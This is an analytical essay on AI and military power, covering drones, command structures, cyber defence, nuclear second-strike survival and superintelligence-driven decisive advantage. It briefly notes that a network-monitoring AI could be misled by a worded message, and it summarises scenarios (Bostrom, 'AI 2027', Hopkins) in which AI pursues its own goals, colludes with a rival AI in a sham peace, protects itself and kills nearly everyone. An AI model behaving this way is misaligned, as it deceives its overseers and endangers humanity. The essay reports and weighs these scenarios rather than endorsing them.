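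War on the Rocks adds that much of the data, from satellite radar to selfies on social media, will be irrelevant, noisy or deliberately false. A model that can write convincing intelligence summaries could also produce thousands of convincing fake selfies.

The forecast about numbers partly undercuts this one, however. A side with plenty of accurate, cheap drones could attack all 20 objects without working out which one was real. Decoys would then protect the launcher only if they were cheaper than the drones sent to destroy them, or if the attacker ran short of drones. The hider might respond by moving the launcher after each attack, and the attacker might adapt in turn. RAND concludes that finding and hiding will remain contested, which is more likely to be right than a prediction about who will win, partly because each side can reuse the other's ideas.

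Machines that deceive the enemy would also endanger civilians. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) examines who is legally responsible if such a system misleads an enemy into killing civilians. The law of war permits tricks such as dummy tanks, but it forbids killing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. Software told only to confuse the enemy might learn that the easiest way is to make ordinary trucks look like missile launchers. Its operators would have to rule that out beforehand, because they could not correct the mistake once the enemy fired.

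### Central against local command

Burdette and colleagues favour *mission command*, the existing compromise in which senior commanders set the objective and local ones decide how to reach it. They expect this to work better than either using a superb AI at headquarters to direct every unit or putting one in every vehicle and letting the units run themselves.

They reason that people delegate mainly because different people know different things, and AI won't remove that problem. A company commander may see a gap in the enemy's line that will close within minutes, while headquarters may know that the fuel needed to exploit the gap has gone to another division. Better advisers would help each of them use what they know, but neither would learn what the other knows unless messages got through, and an enemy will try to jam or falsify those messages.

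This argument would weaken if communications became fast and very hard to jam, because headquarters could then see almost everything front-line troops see. Copies of the same AI at every level might also make delegation less risky. Generals often hesitate to delegate because they fear a subordinate will choose differently than they would. If both used the same model, they would be more likely to judge a situation alike, although the whole army would then share the model's mistakes.

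Governments also will not necessarily choose what works best. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that rulers who fear a coup often forbid initiative and centralise command, even though this makes their armies fight worse. China has traditionally kept tight central control. In a newsletter about a separate study, RAND researchers suggest that a Chinese move to mission command would have a "dramatic effect" on a war with the United States, and could make Chinese units more aggressive and less coordinated in a crisis. A forecaster would therefore need to know how much China's leaders trust their officers, which no benchmark measures. Governments may also want to keep central control over anything that could start a nuclear war, even if doing so puts them at a military disadvantage.

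### Cyber offence against cyber defence

Cyber attackers have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. Burdette and colleagues think AI could reduce this advantage in the long term, mainly by helping programmers write software with far fewer flaws. They still expect attackers to get into some networks.

The benefit could take a long time to appear because partial repairs help less than they seem to, and most of the defender's gains come as the last flaws are removed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, independently. The attacker then has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Removing 90 flaws lowers that chance only to 40%, and the defender has to remove 99 to bring it down to 5%. If AI also raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 30%, the chance of finding at least one of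 ten remaining flaws is 97%, almost as high as before any repairs.

This fits what has happened since the report appeared in January. By December, OpenAI's models had broken into a hardened test network that AISI had expected to withstand the year's releases. That doesn't refute a long-term forecast, but an armed force also has to survive the short term.

Defensive AI also gives attackers a new target. An intruder who takes over the AI that monitors a network may gain access to the whole network. If that AI is a general-purpose model that reads messages, a carefully worded message might be enough to mislead it, even without a programming flaw to exploit. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), written for the British Foreign Office, warns that disrupting or manipulating military AI could weaken strategic stability as countries come to rely on it.

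### Do tactics matter more than technology?

The political scientist Stephen Biddle would object that all this gives too much weight to equipment. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that since about 1918 the outcome of land battles has depended less on the number or quality of each side's weapons than on how each side used its forces. He called the effective methods the "modern system", in which soldiers use cover, spread out, move in small groups while others fire to stop the enemy from shooting back, and hold reserves behind a deep defence. An army that does this well can survive against very lethal weapons that may cause terrible losses in an army that does it badly.

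In March 1918 the German army broke through British lines in France after years of deadlock, without any great new advantage in weapons. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but lost hundreds of tanks to a deep defence and failed to break through. Biddle used a computer reconstruction of one tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War. When the simulated Iraqis avoided mistakes made in the real battle, such as badly prepared positions, American losses rose sharply even though American technology was the same.

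This is a serious problem for the example of 300 fighters and 950 drones. Lanchester's equations have no terms for cover, surprise or training, and the drones lose instead of winning if they arrive in two waves. Better tactics can also change which law applies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beast in the Machine* recounts military historian Trevor Dupuy's finding that deadlier weapons have forced armies to spread out. Dispersed and hidden troops are harder to find and aim at, so the fighting moves away from the square law and towards the linear one. RAND's forecasts about hiding and quantity are therefore in tension, because better deception makes an advantage in numbers matter less.

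Burdette and colleagues could fairly reply that much of their advice, on deception, delegation and massing cheap forces, is about how forces are used, which Biddle considers most important. They also assume rivals of similar strength, while Biddle's 1991 case involved two very unequal armies. Gaps in skill should matter less when both sides are competent.

AI might also change how armies acquire skill. It takes years to train a good tank commander, but an air force can copy a good piloting program onto 950 drones in an afternoon. If general AI made competent tactics as easy to copy as software, tactical skill would no longer be scarce, and numbers and equipment would matter more than they did in Biddle's cases. This applies best to machines, since an infantry unit with an excellent AI adviser still has to dig its trenches, practise moving under fire, and trust the people on either side. In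 2023, Biddle found more continuity between the war in Ukraine and earlier wars than talk of a revolution suggested, with artillery, trenches and deep defences still very important. Drones have become far more important there since, so that judgement may need revising, but soldiers have reacted to them by spreading out and hiding even more.

### New weapons and old organisations

Even good technology and tactics may achieve little in an organisation built for something else. Defence analysts use the term *revolution in military affairs* for a change in methods and organisation, often driven by technology, that makes the old way of fighting obsolete. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range assessments, brought the idea to Washington from Soviet writers of the 1980s. *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022) quotes his view that the revolution happens "only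 when new concepts of operation develop", and in many cases only when new military organisations develop too.

Germany's tank forces are a standard example. In 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, but Germany had put many of its tanks in fast divisions, separate from the slow infantry. Daniels also cites aircraft carriers. The United States and Japan both had advanced ones in 1941, and he credits American methods for the decisive advantage. That case is less clear than he suggests. Japan was the first to send six carriers on a single raid, at Pearl Harbor, and American shipyards later outbuilt Japan's many times over, so the carrier war shows the advantage of quantity at least as well.

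In 2022 Daniels found that neither the United States nor China had changed its military organisations because of AI, and he thought a revolution unlikely in the near term. Ukraine has since made the kind of change Marshall had in mind, turning its drone forces into a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024. The United States will fly its planned 500 uncrewed jets alongside crewed fighters, a new method that still keeps the crewed fighter at the centre.

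This is broadly consistent with RAND's view. According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and colleagues say the problem is as much organisational as technological, and suggest that the advantage may go to the side that manages the transition best, regardless of who has the cleverest algorithm. Another RAND paper, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), recommends that the Pentagon keep changing its culture to become more agile. But the organisational problem limits what we can learn from the forecast, because predicting that quantity will win also requires predicting that an air force run largely by fighter pilots will buy thousands of mediocre aircraft and accept losing many of them.

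Augustine's figures suggest how easily it could fail to do so. A tenfold rise in 20 years is about 12% a year. If the enemy's fighter starts out costing 4.7 times as much as a drone, and the drone's price grows at that rate while the fighter's stays the same, the ratio falls to three in about four years. At equal budgets, that is the break-even point against a fighter nine times as effective. The comparison is a little unfair, because the added money would presumably buy a better drone. But each improvement would seem sensible to the officers who asked for it, and after enough improvements the air force would again own a small number of expensive aircraft.

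### The comparison with electricity

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe would look for AI's effects more widely. In *Engines of Power* (2023), they point out that theories of military innovation mostly concern fairly narrow inventions, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power, electricity or the computer, which improves over a long period and spreads through the whole economy. They argue that such technologies affect armed forces broadly, after a long delay, and in large part indirectly, by making industry more productive. In their view, countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology gain most.

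Electricity is the paper's main example. Practical generators date from around 1870, but military radio came only around 1900, and working radar only in the 1930s. Meanwhile, electric motors were changing how factories made everything from shells to trucks.

RAND's four contests are all about fighting or commanding, so they leave out indirect effects of this kind. AI's largest military effect might come from cheaper factories, faster research or a richer economy that can pay for a larger army. Even in the contest between quantity and quality, a country has to build the 950 drones, and using AI to make motors and batteries at half the price may help it more than a better piloting program would.

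The delay may not apply as well to AI, because electrification required power stations, cables and rebuilt factories, whereas an armed force can install a new language model on an existing network. The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven within months. Capable AI might also help organisations adopt it by rewriting old software or training staff. But an air force still has to build bases and buy aircraft. Daniels' signs of a coming revolution also include reliable testing and new military doctrine, both of which take time because many people have to agree on them.

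Parts of RAND's forecast could therefore come true at very different speeds. Software for deception or for finding flaws could spread within months of becoming good enough. Large fleets of cheap aircraft depend on factories and budgets, and mission command depends on whether a government trusts its officers, so correct predictions about either may take decades to come true.

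## Whether AI could find hidden nuclear forces

Destroying nine out of ten enemy missile launchers would be a major success in a conventional war, but if the missiles are nuclear, the remaining launcher can still destroy a city. AI would therefore have to help a country find nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before it could safely attack them. A country with that ability could threaten its rival without fearing retaliation, so few forecasts about military AI matter more.

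A *second-strike force* consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. A *disarming first strike* is an attack meant to destroy all of them. In March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't take away a country's ability to retaliate, mainly because submarines and missile trucks are so hard to find and destroy all at once.

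### Why submarines are hard to find

Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies detect submarines mostly by sound. A missile submarine is about 170 metres long, but its designers keep it quiet by isolating the machinery from the hull and shaping the propeller to reduce noise. Stefanick (2025) reports in *Undersea nuclear forces* that submarines seem to be detecting each other at ever shorter distances, even though sonar keeps improving. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

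*Active sonar*, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, can find a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it has time to leave. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but only nearby sensors can measure the disturbance. Radar satellites can sometimes detect traces of a wake on the surface, though Stefanick found no evidence that they can reliably track a submarine moving slowly at great depth.

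A searcher who finds a submarine may soon lose it. After 12 hours at 5 knots (nautical miles per hour), the submarine may be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of its last known position. That area is π × 60², or about 11,300 square nautical miles, roughly the size of Switzerland. The area grows with the square of the time, so after 24 hours it is four times as large.

Suppose a searcher moves at 10 knots and hears any submarine within 5 nautical miles. It sweeps 100 square nautical miles an hour, but after 12 hours the area the submarine could be in is growing by nearly 1,900 an hour. Keeping up would take 19 searchers, and the submarine can also slip into water they have already searched. If it moves at random, the chance of finding it is about 1 − e^(−*S*/*A*), where *S* is the total area swept and *A* is the area it could be in. Sweeping an area equal to *A* gives a 63% chance of finding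 it, and a 95% chance takes three times as much searching.

Soviet submarines were less safe than today's from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was fairly good at tracking them. They were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia and China mostly keep theirs in *bastions*, areas close to home that ships, aircraft and mines can protect. A bastion is a smaller area to search but more dangerous to enter.

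### Which limits AI relaxes

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts how the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. The argument that AI threatens a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack builds on theirs. AI could combine sonar, magnetic readings, satellite radar and intercepted messages, and direct large fleets of uncrewed vehicles to search the areas these sources miss.

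AI should help most with processing the data. According to Stefanick, software searching an ocean must decide thousands or even millions of times an hour whether it has detected a submarine or only noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 10,000, it produces 100 false alarms an hour. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more submarines. A program that could reliably tell a submarine from a whale or a trawler would ease this trade-off considerably.

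But even a very good program has more trouble detecting submarines as they get quieter. With the simplest methods, if a weak, random sound becomes half as strong, the program must listen about four times as long to detect it. If a submarine becomes 100 times quieter, the listening time needed rises from a minute to about a week, and by then the submarine has gone. AI can do better by learning the patterns in a particular submarine's sound, but the ocean distorts those patterns on the way to the sensor. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warming is changing how sound travels underwater, so detection ranges will change regardless of progress in AI.

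In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, offers a real improvement in detection, and that this improvement is gradual. He thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Coverage is harder to improve with software. A fixed sensor that detects submarines within 5 km covers about 79 square kilometres, so covering 30 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 380,000 such sensors, even with no overlap. AI could replace the crews of underwater vehicles and might make the vehicles cheaper to build. The vehicles would still need power and some way to report without revealing themselves, and many would have to operate where an enemy could sabotage them.

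### Finding a truck and hitting it

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. The crews hide them in tunnels and under bridges or netting, and can move them at night or under cloud. AI looks much better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and there are plenty of parade photographs of the trucks to train AI on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and then bombard, by orders of magnitude.

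The attacker's weapons still have to arrive before the truck leaves. A truck driving at 40 km/h can travel 20 km in half an hour, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China. If it could drive in any direction, it might be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Cutting the flight time to ten minutes reduces this area to about 140 square kilometres, and real trucks can reach less of it because they need ground they can drive on.

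*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) uses a RAND model to estimate how many warheads such an attack would need. If missiles from a submarine take ten minutes to arrive, covering one launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from close by. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might work, which would make the threat more believable. But an attacker would have to move these weapons close to the launchers, and the defender would probably notice.

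A warhead that could detect the truck and steer towards it would change this calculation. The guidance software on Ukrainian drones does something similar at 20 metres per second, but a warhead arriving from space has far less time and faces much harsher conditions. Geist and Lohn doubted that AI would remove this limit by 2040.

### The odds of destroying everything

Suppose an enemy has 10 missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 0.95 probability of destroying each one. If the attacks are independent, the chance of destroying all 10 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. At 0.99 per submarine, it is about 0.90. Adding 100 mobile launchers would make destroying the entire force much harder.

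| Targets | 95% chance against each | 99% against each | 99.9% against each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 mobile launchers | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| All 110 | 0.4% | 33% | 90% |

By this arithmetic, large forces are safer than small ones. Britain's nuclear force consists only of submarines, and normally just one is on patrol. An attacker with a 95% chance against that submarine has the same chance against Britain's whole force at sea, and satellites can easily see the submarines in port.

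The results also depend heavily on whether the attacker's chances against each submarine are independent. Suppose all 10 submarines have the same pump, and an AI may have learned to recognise its sound. If there is a 95% chance that the method works on every submarine and a 5% chance that it works on none, the chance of destroying any one submarine is still 95%. But because the submarines share a weakness, the attacker also has a 95% chance of destroying all 10, compared with 60% if the chances were independent.

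A shared weakness on the attacker's side has the opposite effect. Suppose its weapons and sensors seem to give it a 99% chance of destroying each submarine, but there is a 20% chance that the defender has secretly learned to fool the software that all the searchers use. If being fooled cuts the chance of destroying each submarine to 50%, the overall chance of destroying all 10 falls from 90% to about 72%. Better weapons could not raise it much above 80%, because the 20% chance of being fooled would remain.

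The attacker can practise tracking submarines one at a time and attacking models of launchers, but it can't find such a flaw by rehearsing the whole plan against the real enemy, because that would look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president told that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, and whether he would then risk the country on it. A cautious president probably wouldn't, but one who thought an enemy attack was about to begin might accept much worse odds.

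### What the defender can do

Decoys are cheap, and AI can make them more convincing. Suppose a country with 100 mobile launchers adds 400 dummy trucks that move and look like the real ones. At three warheads per vehicle, an attacker would need 1,500 warheads instead of 300. That is close to the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

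According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks "fog of war machines", the deception software in RAND's forecast, may also help nuclear deterrence hold. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) likewise finds that the technologies that could track missile forces could also help those forces survive, by improving deception, warning and communication. The defender doesn't necessarily need AI as good as the attacker's, because even netting over a road hides a truck from some sensors.

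Jamming can drown out sonar or cut the links between sensors, and anti-satellite weapons can open gaps in satellite coverage for launchers to move through. But destroying satellites is so provocative that a government might hesitate until it was too late. It could change its patrols with less risk, by sending more submarines to sea in a crisis and moving its launchers more often and less predictably.

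Stefanick thinks new undersea technology will probably help the defender more. Sensors and underwater drones are easier to install and maintain near home than off a distant enemy's coast, so Russia and China can use them to detect American submarines that come looking for theirs. Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission in *China's Undersea Strategy* that China's expansion of undersea power is arguably the most consequential since the Cold War.

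A country can also build more warheads, so that even a small surviving fraction could do terrible damage. Winter-Levy estimates that a single submarine may carry as many as 200. Or the country can adopt *launch on warning*, firing its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Missiles in silos could then be used even if the attacker knew exactly where they were. But leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to fire, and warning systems can be wrong, as when a Soviet system falsely reported an American attack in 1983.

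### Stopping the missiles that survive

An attacker that misses a few weapons might still hope to prevent their launch or shoot them down. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to interfere with launch orders. AISI's tests show models improving quickly at breaking into networks, but nuclear command networks are among the best protected and have many backups. A break-in might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy more launchers. It might not prevent retaliation altogether, since British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed.

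Missile defence works best after a successful first strike, when fewer warheads are left to shoot down. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, an attack destroys 90% of them, and defences stop 90% of the rest. On average three get through, compared with 30 if the attacker had relied on either method alone. Real defences would also stop a larger share of 30 warheads than of 300. But if each interception is independent and succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of stopping all 30 is about 4%.

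AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, predict their paths and perhaps design cheaper interceptors. But the interceptors would take years to build, and decoys are usually cheaper. Winter-Levy cites a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop other weapons, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean by itself.

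Whether an attacker would accept three surviving warheads is a political question. Many academics think the prospect of losing even a few cities would deter any sane leader. American policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. People who accept the case for damage limitation have reason to worry about AI well before it can find every weapon.

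### When a false belief is enough

In 2017 RAND held three workshops for the study by Geist and Lohn. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that AI could allow a state to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because the enemy could fool the software. Rival governments are unlikely to agree on the question if these experts could not. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to seem effective to be dangerous, and that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works.

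If Russia's leaders believed American AI could find their mobile launchers, a false alarm would become much more dangerous, even if the launchers were in fact safe. The leaders could no longer wait to see whether a reported attack was real, and would have to decide within minutes, before the warheads arrived. Fear of this kind may already have influenced Russia's choice of missiles. Russia had planned to replace its large silo-based missiles with mobile ones, but according to Geist and Lohn, fear for the mobile ones helped push it back towards silos. The new silo-based missile, Sarmat, would probably have to launch during an attack to survive.

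Michael Horowitz, who tested automation bias with Lauren Kahn, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the less confidence a nuclear state has in its second strike, the more likely it is to adopt AI itself in dangerous ways that speed up escalation. It might automate part of its response so that an attack on its leaders could not prevent retaliation. This could increase the risk of accidental war even if no other country was ever able to disarm it.

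Reassuring a worried rival would be difficult. Other countries would probably notice if the United States filled a sea with sensors, but they might not notice if it used better software on the data it already collects, and they would have no good way to check a promise that it hadn't. Geist and Lohn suggest agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers. Inspectors could verify compliance without examining any software. The United States might also alarm Russia and China by accident in trying to track North Korea's few launchers, because both fear that the same technology could later work against them.

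### What nobody can rule out

Some of these limits will hold however capable the searcher is. The area where a lost submarine could be hiding will still grow with the square of the time since contact was lost, weapons will take time to arrive, and a strike on 110 targets will need very high reliability against each one. An analyst can also estimate fairly well what known types of sensor could do if AI processed their data perfectly.

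Detection range is different, because a new physical method could increase it by an amount nobody can estimate today. In the earlier example, covering 30 million square kilometres of ocean took about 380,000 sensors with a range of 5 km. With a range of 50 km, 3,800 would be enough, and with 500 km, fewer than 40. A coverage problem that now looks hopeless could become easy after one discovery in physics. AI might help make that discovery, or show that no such method exists.

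The experts' forecasts reflect this difficulty. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, which is close to Sanchez's view. But *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University study that looks ahead to the 2050s, warned that the task of keeping submarines hidden "may be insuperable". Sanchez assesses proposed technologies one by one, so his argument seems much stronger for those than for methods nobody has thought of.

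A large lead in AI could also overcome financial limits. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the requirements for a disarming strike are physically possible but prohibitively expensive. If AI made one country's factories a hundred times as productive, 380,000 sensors might be affordable. The other side could respond with cheap decoys or launch on warning, so the attacker's costs would have to fall faster than the cost of these responses. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could let one side exploit an advantage before the other adapted, but they still expect testing, military planning and politics to slow the attacker.

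*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a thought experiment in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first patrol, navies would have sensors they would otherwise not have expected for a century. A tenfold gain may be unrealistic because new sensors have to be tested at sea, where AI can't speed up the weather or a long patrol. But a forecast that submarines will be safe for decades normally assumes that research will continue at roughly its usual pace, and AI may make that assumption wrong.

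## Scenarios in which superintelligence gives one side a decisive lead

Some writers argue that the first holder of superintelligence could defeat all its rivals together, whether by finding every hidden missile or by some other method. They call a lead this large a *decisive strategic advantage*. No country has ever had one over the whole world, so the evidence consists of arguments, historical comparisons and fictional scenarios.

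### From Bostrom to the Senate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought much would depend on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before any other begins the same transition. If it takes decades, several projects will probably have similar systems throughout. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen. Bostrom worried most about AI that pursues goals of its own, so in many of his scenarios the AI itself, rather than the government or company that built it, gains the advantage.

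In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors turned the idea into a month-by-month story, *AI 2027*. A fictional American company automates its AI research, and China steals one of the company's models. By August 2027, American officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave an enemy defenceless against cyberattack, and whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. They also draw up plans to attack Chinese data centres.

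The story has two endings. In one, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace, and in 2030 the successor they designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the Americans slow down, build an AI they can trust, and stay ahead. Both countries build robots and weapons on a huge scale, but they don't fight a major war in either ending.

RAND's version is more cautious. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. The testimony drew on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. The first of their five problems is "wonder weapons", and their main example is a cyberattack so thorough that the enemy can't retaliate in kind. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Mitre as saying only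 that general AI "might" produce such a weapon. He and Predd also point out that physicists in 1939 could already see roughly how an atomic bomb would work, while nobody can yet describe how general AI would lead to a wonder weapon.

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They considered the danger of one side gaining a decisive lead so serious that they expected rivals to sabotage a leading project before it could finish.

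These writers disagree about who would win and how, but a decisive advantage for one side requires all of the following:

1. One actor leads in AI.
2. The lead lasts.
3. AI research yields a superior weapon or plan.
4. Factories and armed forces can carry it out in time.
5. Rivals neither counter it nor strike first.

### Getting ahead and staying ahead

The best argument for a single lasting leader is that better AI could speed up AI research, which would produce still better AI. Once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best AI also has the best researchers and can run thousands of copies of them. A short lead could then matter far more than it does now. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a rival six months behind has AI that handles tasks about a third as long. If research speeds up until that length doubles every month, the rival's AI handles tasks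 only 1/64 as long.

So far the race has been close. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods, note that four companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and each briefly took the top scores. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts open Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones. A security researcher told the magazine that China also runs models it doesn't release, so the real gap may be smaller or larger. The feedback argument is mainly about a period that has barely begun, so the close race to date doesn't refute it. But in a race this close, several companies could enter that period within weeks of each other.

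A rival could end the leader's advantage overnight by stealing its model, as nearly happens in *AI 2027*. But a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. Congress has ordered the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft or sabotage, according to Lawfare.

It is also unclear who the single leader would be, because a company that builds superintelligence would have no army and might not be under the control of a government that has one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that even a limited disagreement between a company and a government can cause a lot of trouble.

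A leader must also be willing to use its advantage. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years, far longer than any current lead in AI, and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make the Soviets accept international control of atomic weapons, but the American government did not follow his advice. Bostrom accepts that scruples and a dislike of huge gambles limit human leaders, but points out that a machine might have neither.

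### A better weapon or a better plan

*Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a thesis for the US Army's staff college, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that there are no hard problems, "only problems that are hard to a certain level of intelligence". If Yudkowsky is right, a superintelligence will find a way to win that people have missed. Few of the abilities Hopkins lists for such a machine are conventional weapons. It might impersonate officials in real time, tailor propaganda to each person, or raise an insurgent force. In the plan he outlines for an adversary of the United States, the AI protects itself and its owner, disables any rival superintelligence and weakens the great powers.

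Many moderate advantages might therefore be as decisive as one wonder weapon. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in a 2020 essay about the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with some 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. His steel and horses mattered, but he also exploited local politics and had tens of thousands of indigenous allies. Similarly, an AI that was very good at diplomacy might not have to outproduce the rest of the world if it could win over half of it as allies.

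The comparison has limits. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war, and the Aztecs could not destroy Spanish cities in return. They also had no Spanish advisers, whereas a modern rival would probably have AI only somewhat worse than the leader's.

Yudkowsky's claim also seems too strong. Some problems are hard because nobody has collected the information or because an experiment takes time. More intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, but it can't locate a submarine that no sensor has detected. Still, people's inability to name the winning weapon is weak evidence that none exists. Nobody in 1900 could have named the atomic bomb, and people may be unable to foresee the methods of an agent smarter than themselves. This makes the premise hard to refute, but it also means there is little direct evidence for it.

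### How long it takes to build a weapon

Suppose a new weapon now takes five years to design and three years to build and test. A superintelligence that designs it in a week cuts the total from eight years to about three.

| Assumption | Design | Building and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods | 5 years | 3 years | 8 years |
| AI designs the weapon | 1 week | 3 years | about 3 years |
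| AI also halves the remaining work | 1 week | 18 months | about 18 months |
| The weapon is software | 1 week | 1 month | about 5 weeks |

In the second row, design is about 260 times faster, but the weapon arrives only 2.7 times sooner. Even instant design would barely shorten the wait further, so the leader can then gain time only by building and testing faster.

The atomic bomb shows that producing a weapon can take far more work than designing it. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending. More than 80% went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium. Production still limited the arsenal after the war, and in mid-1946 the United States had only nine bombs.

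If a weapon takes a long time to build, a rival has time to notice it and prepare a defence, but the delay doesn't by itself reduce the leader's head start. A rival six months behind that builds the same weapon at the same speed will get it six months later, whether building takes three years or ten. If the weapon takes three years, and the rival learns of it after one year and can build a defence in 18 months, the defence will be ready six months before the weapon.

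The best reply is that AI will speed up the factories too. In *AI 2027*, converted car plants help raise production to about a million robots a month in 2028. The scenario draws on the Second World War, when American car makers switched to making weapons. But Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 and did not reach one aircraft an hour until 1944. A superintelligence could presumably avoid many of Ford's mistakes, but it would still have to wait for machine tools, chips and electricity until its own robots could supply them.

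Much therefore depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes about ten doublings. That would take a decade if the number doubled every year, giving the rest of the world plenty of time to react, but less than a year if it doubled every month. No factory today comes close to the monthly rate, but nobody has shown that it is physically impossible.

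Armed forces also need time to learn how to use new weapons and software. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in war, because armies take years to absorb AI. That claim fits a weapon that needs new bases, trained crews and a different way of fighting, but it is too strong for software such as Maven's language model.

Cyber weapons largely escape these delays, which is probably why Mitre and Predd chose one as their main example. The leading side could copy an attack program onto thousands of computers in an afternoon. But past cyberattacks have done little to decide wars, and an attacker can't easily rehearse against networks that have no outside connection. So although a superintelligence could deploy cyber weapons fastest, they are among the weapons least likely to end a war by themselves. They might do so in combination with other weapons, but those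 would still have to be produced.

### Rivals with time to respond

A rival can deter the leader without matching its weapon if it can make an attack too damaging to the attacker. A nuclear-armed country can do that as long as enough of its missiles would survive a disarming strike. Hopkins counts five earlier military revolutions in the West, from the creation of the modern state to nuclear weapons, and says that each gave its first adopters an advantage only until others copied them. Four of the five took place without a machine that could speed up the next invention, so they may be a poor guide to a race between AIs. Nuclear weapons are the closest case, and another country took four years to copy them.

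A counterargument is that rivals may not understand the danger until it is too late. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published in Chinese military journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles were mostly about using AI to find and strike targets faster and to improve logistics. They contained little about escalation or AI that escapes human control, which Western analysts discuss often. This is weak evidence about China's real plans, because Chinese leaders can discuss superintelligence in secret and published articles may not match what the army does. Still, it suggests that American strategists shouldn't assume Chinese officers see the race the same way they do.

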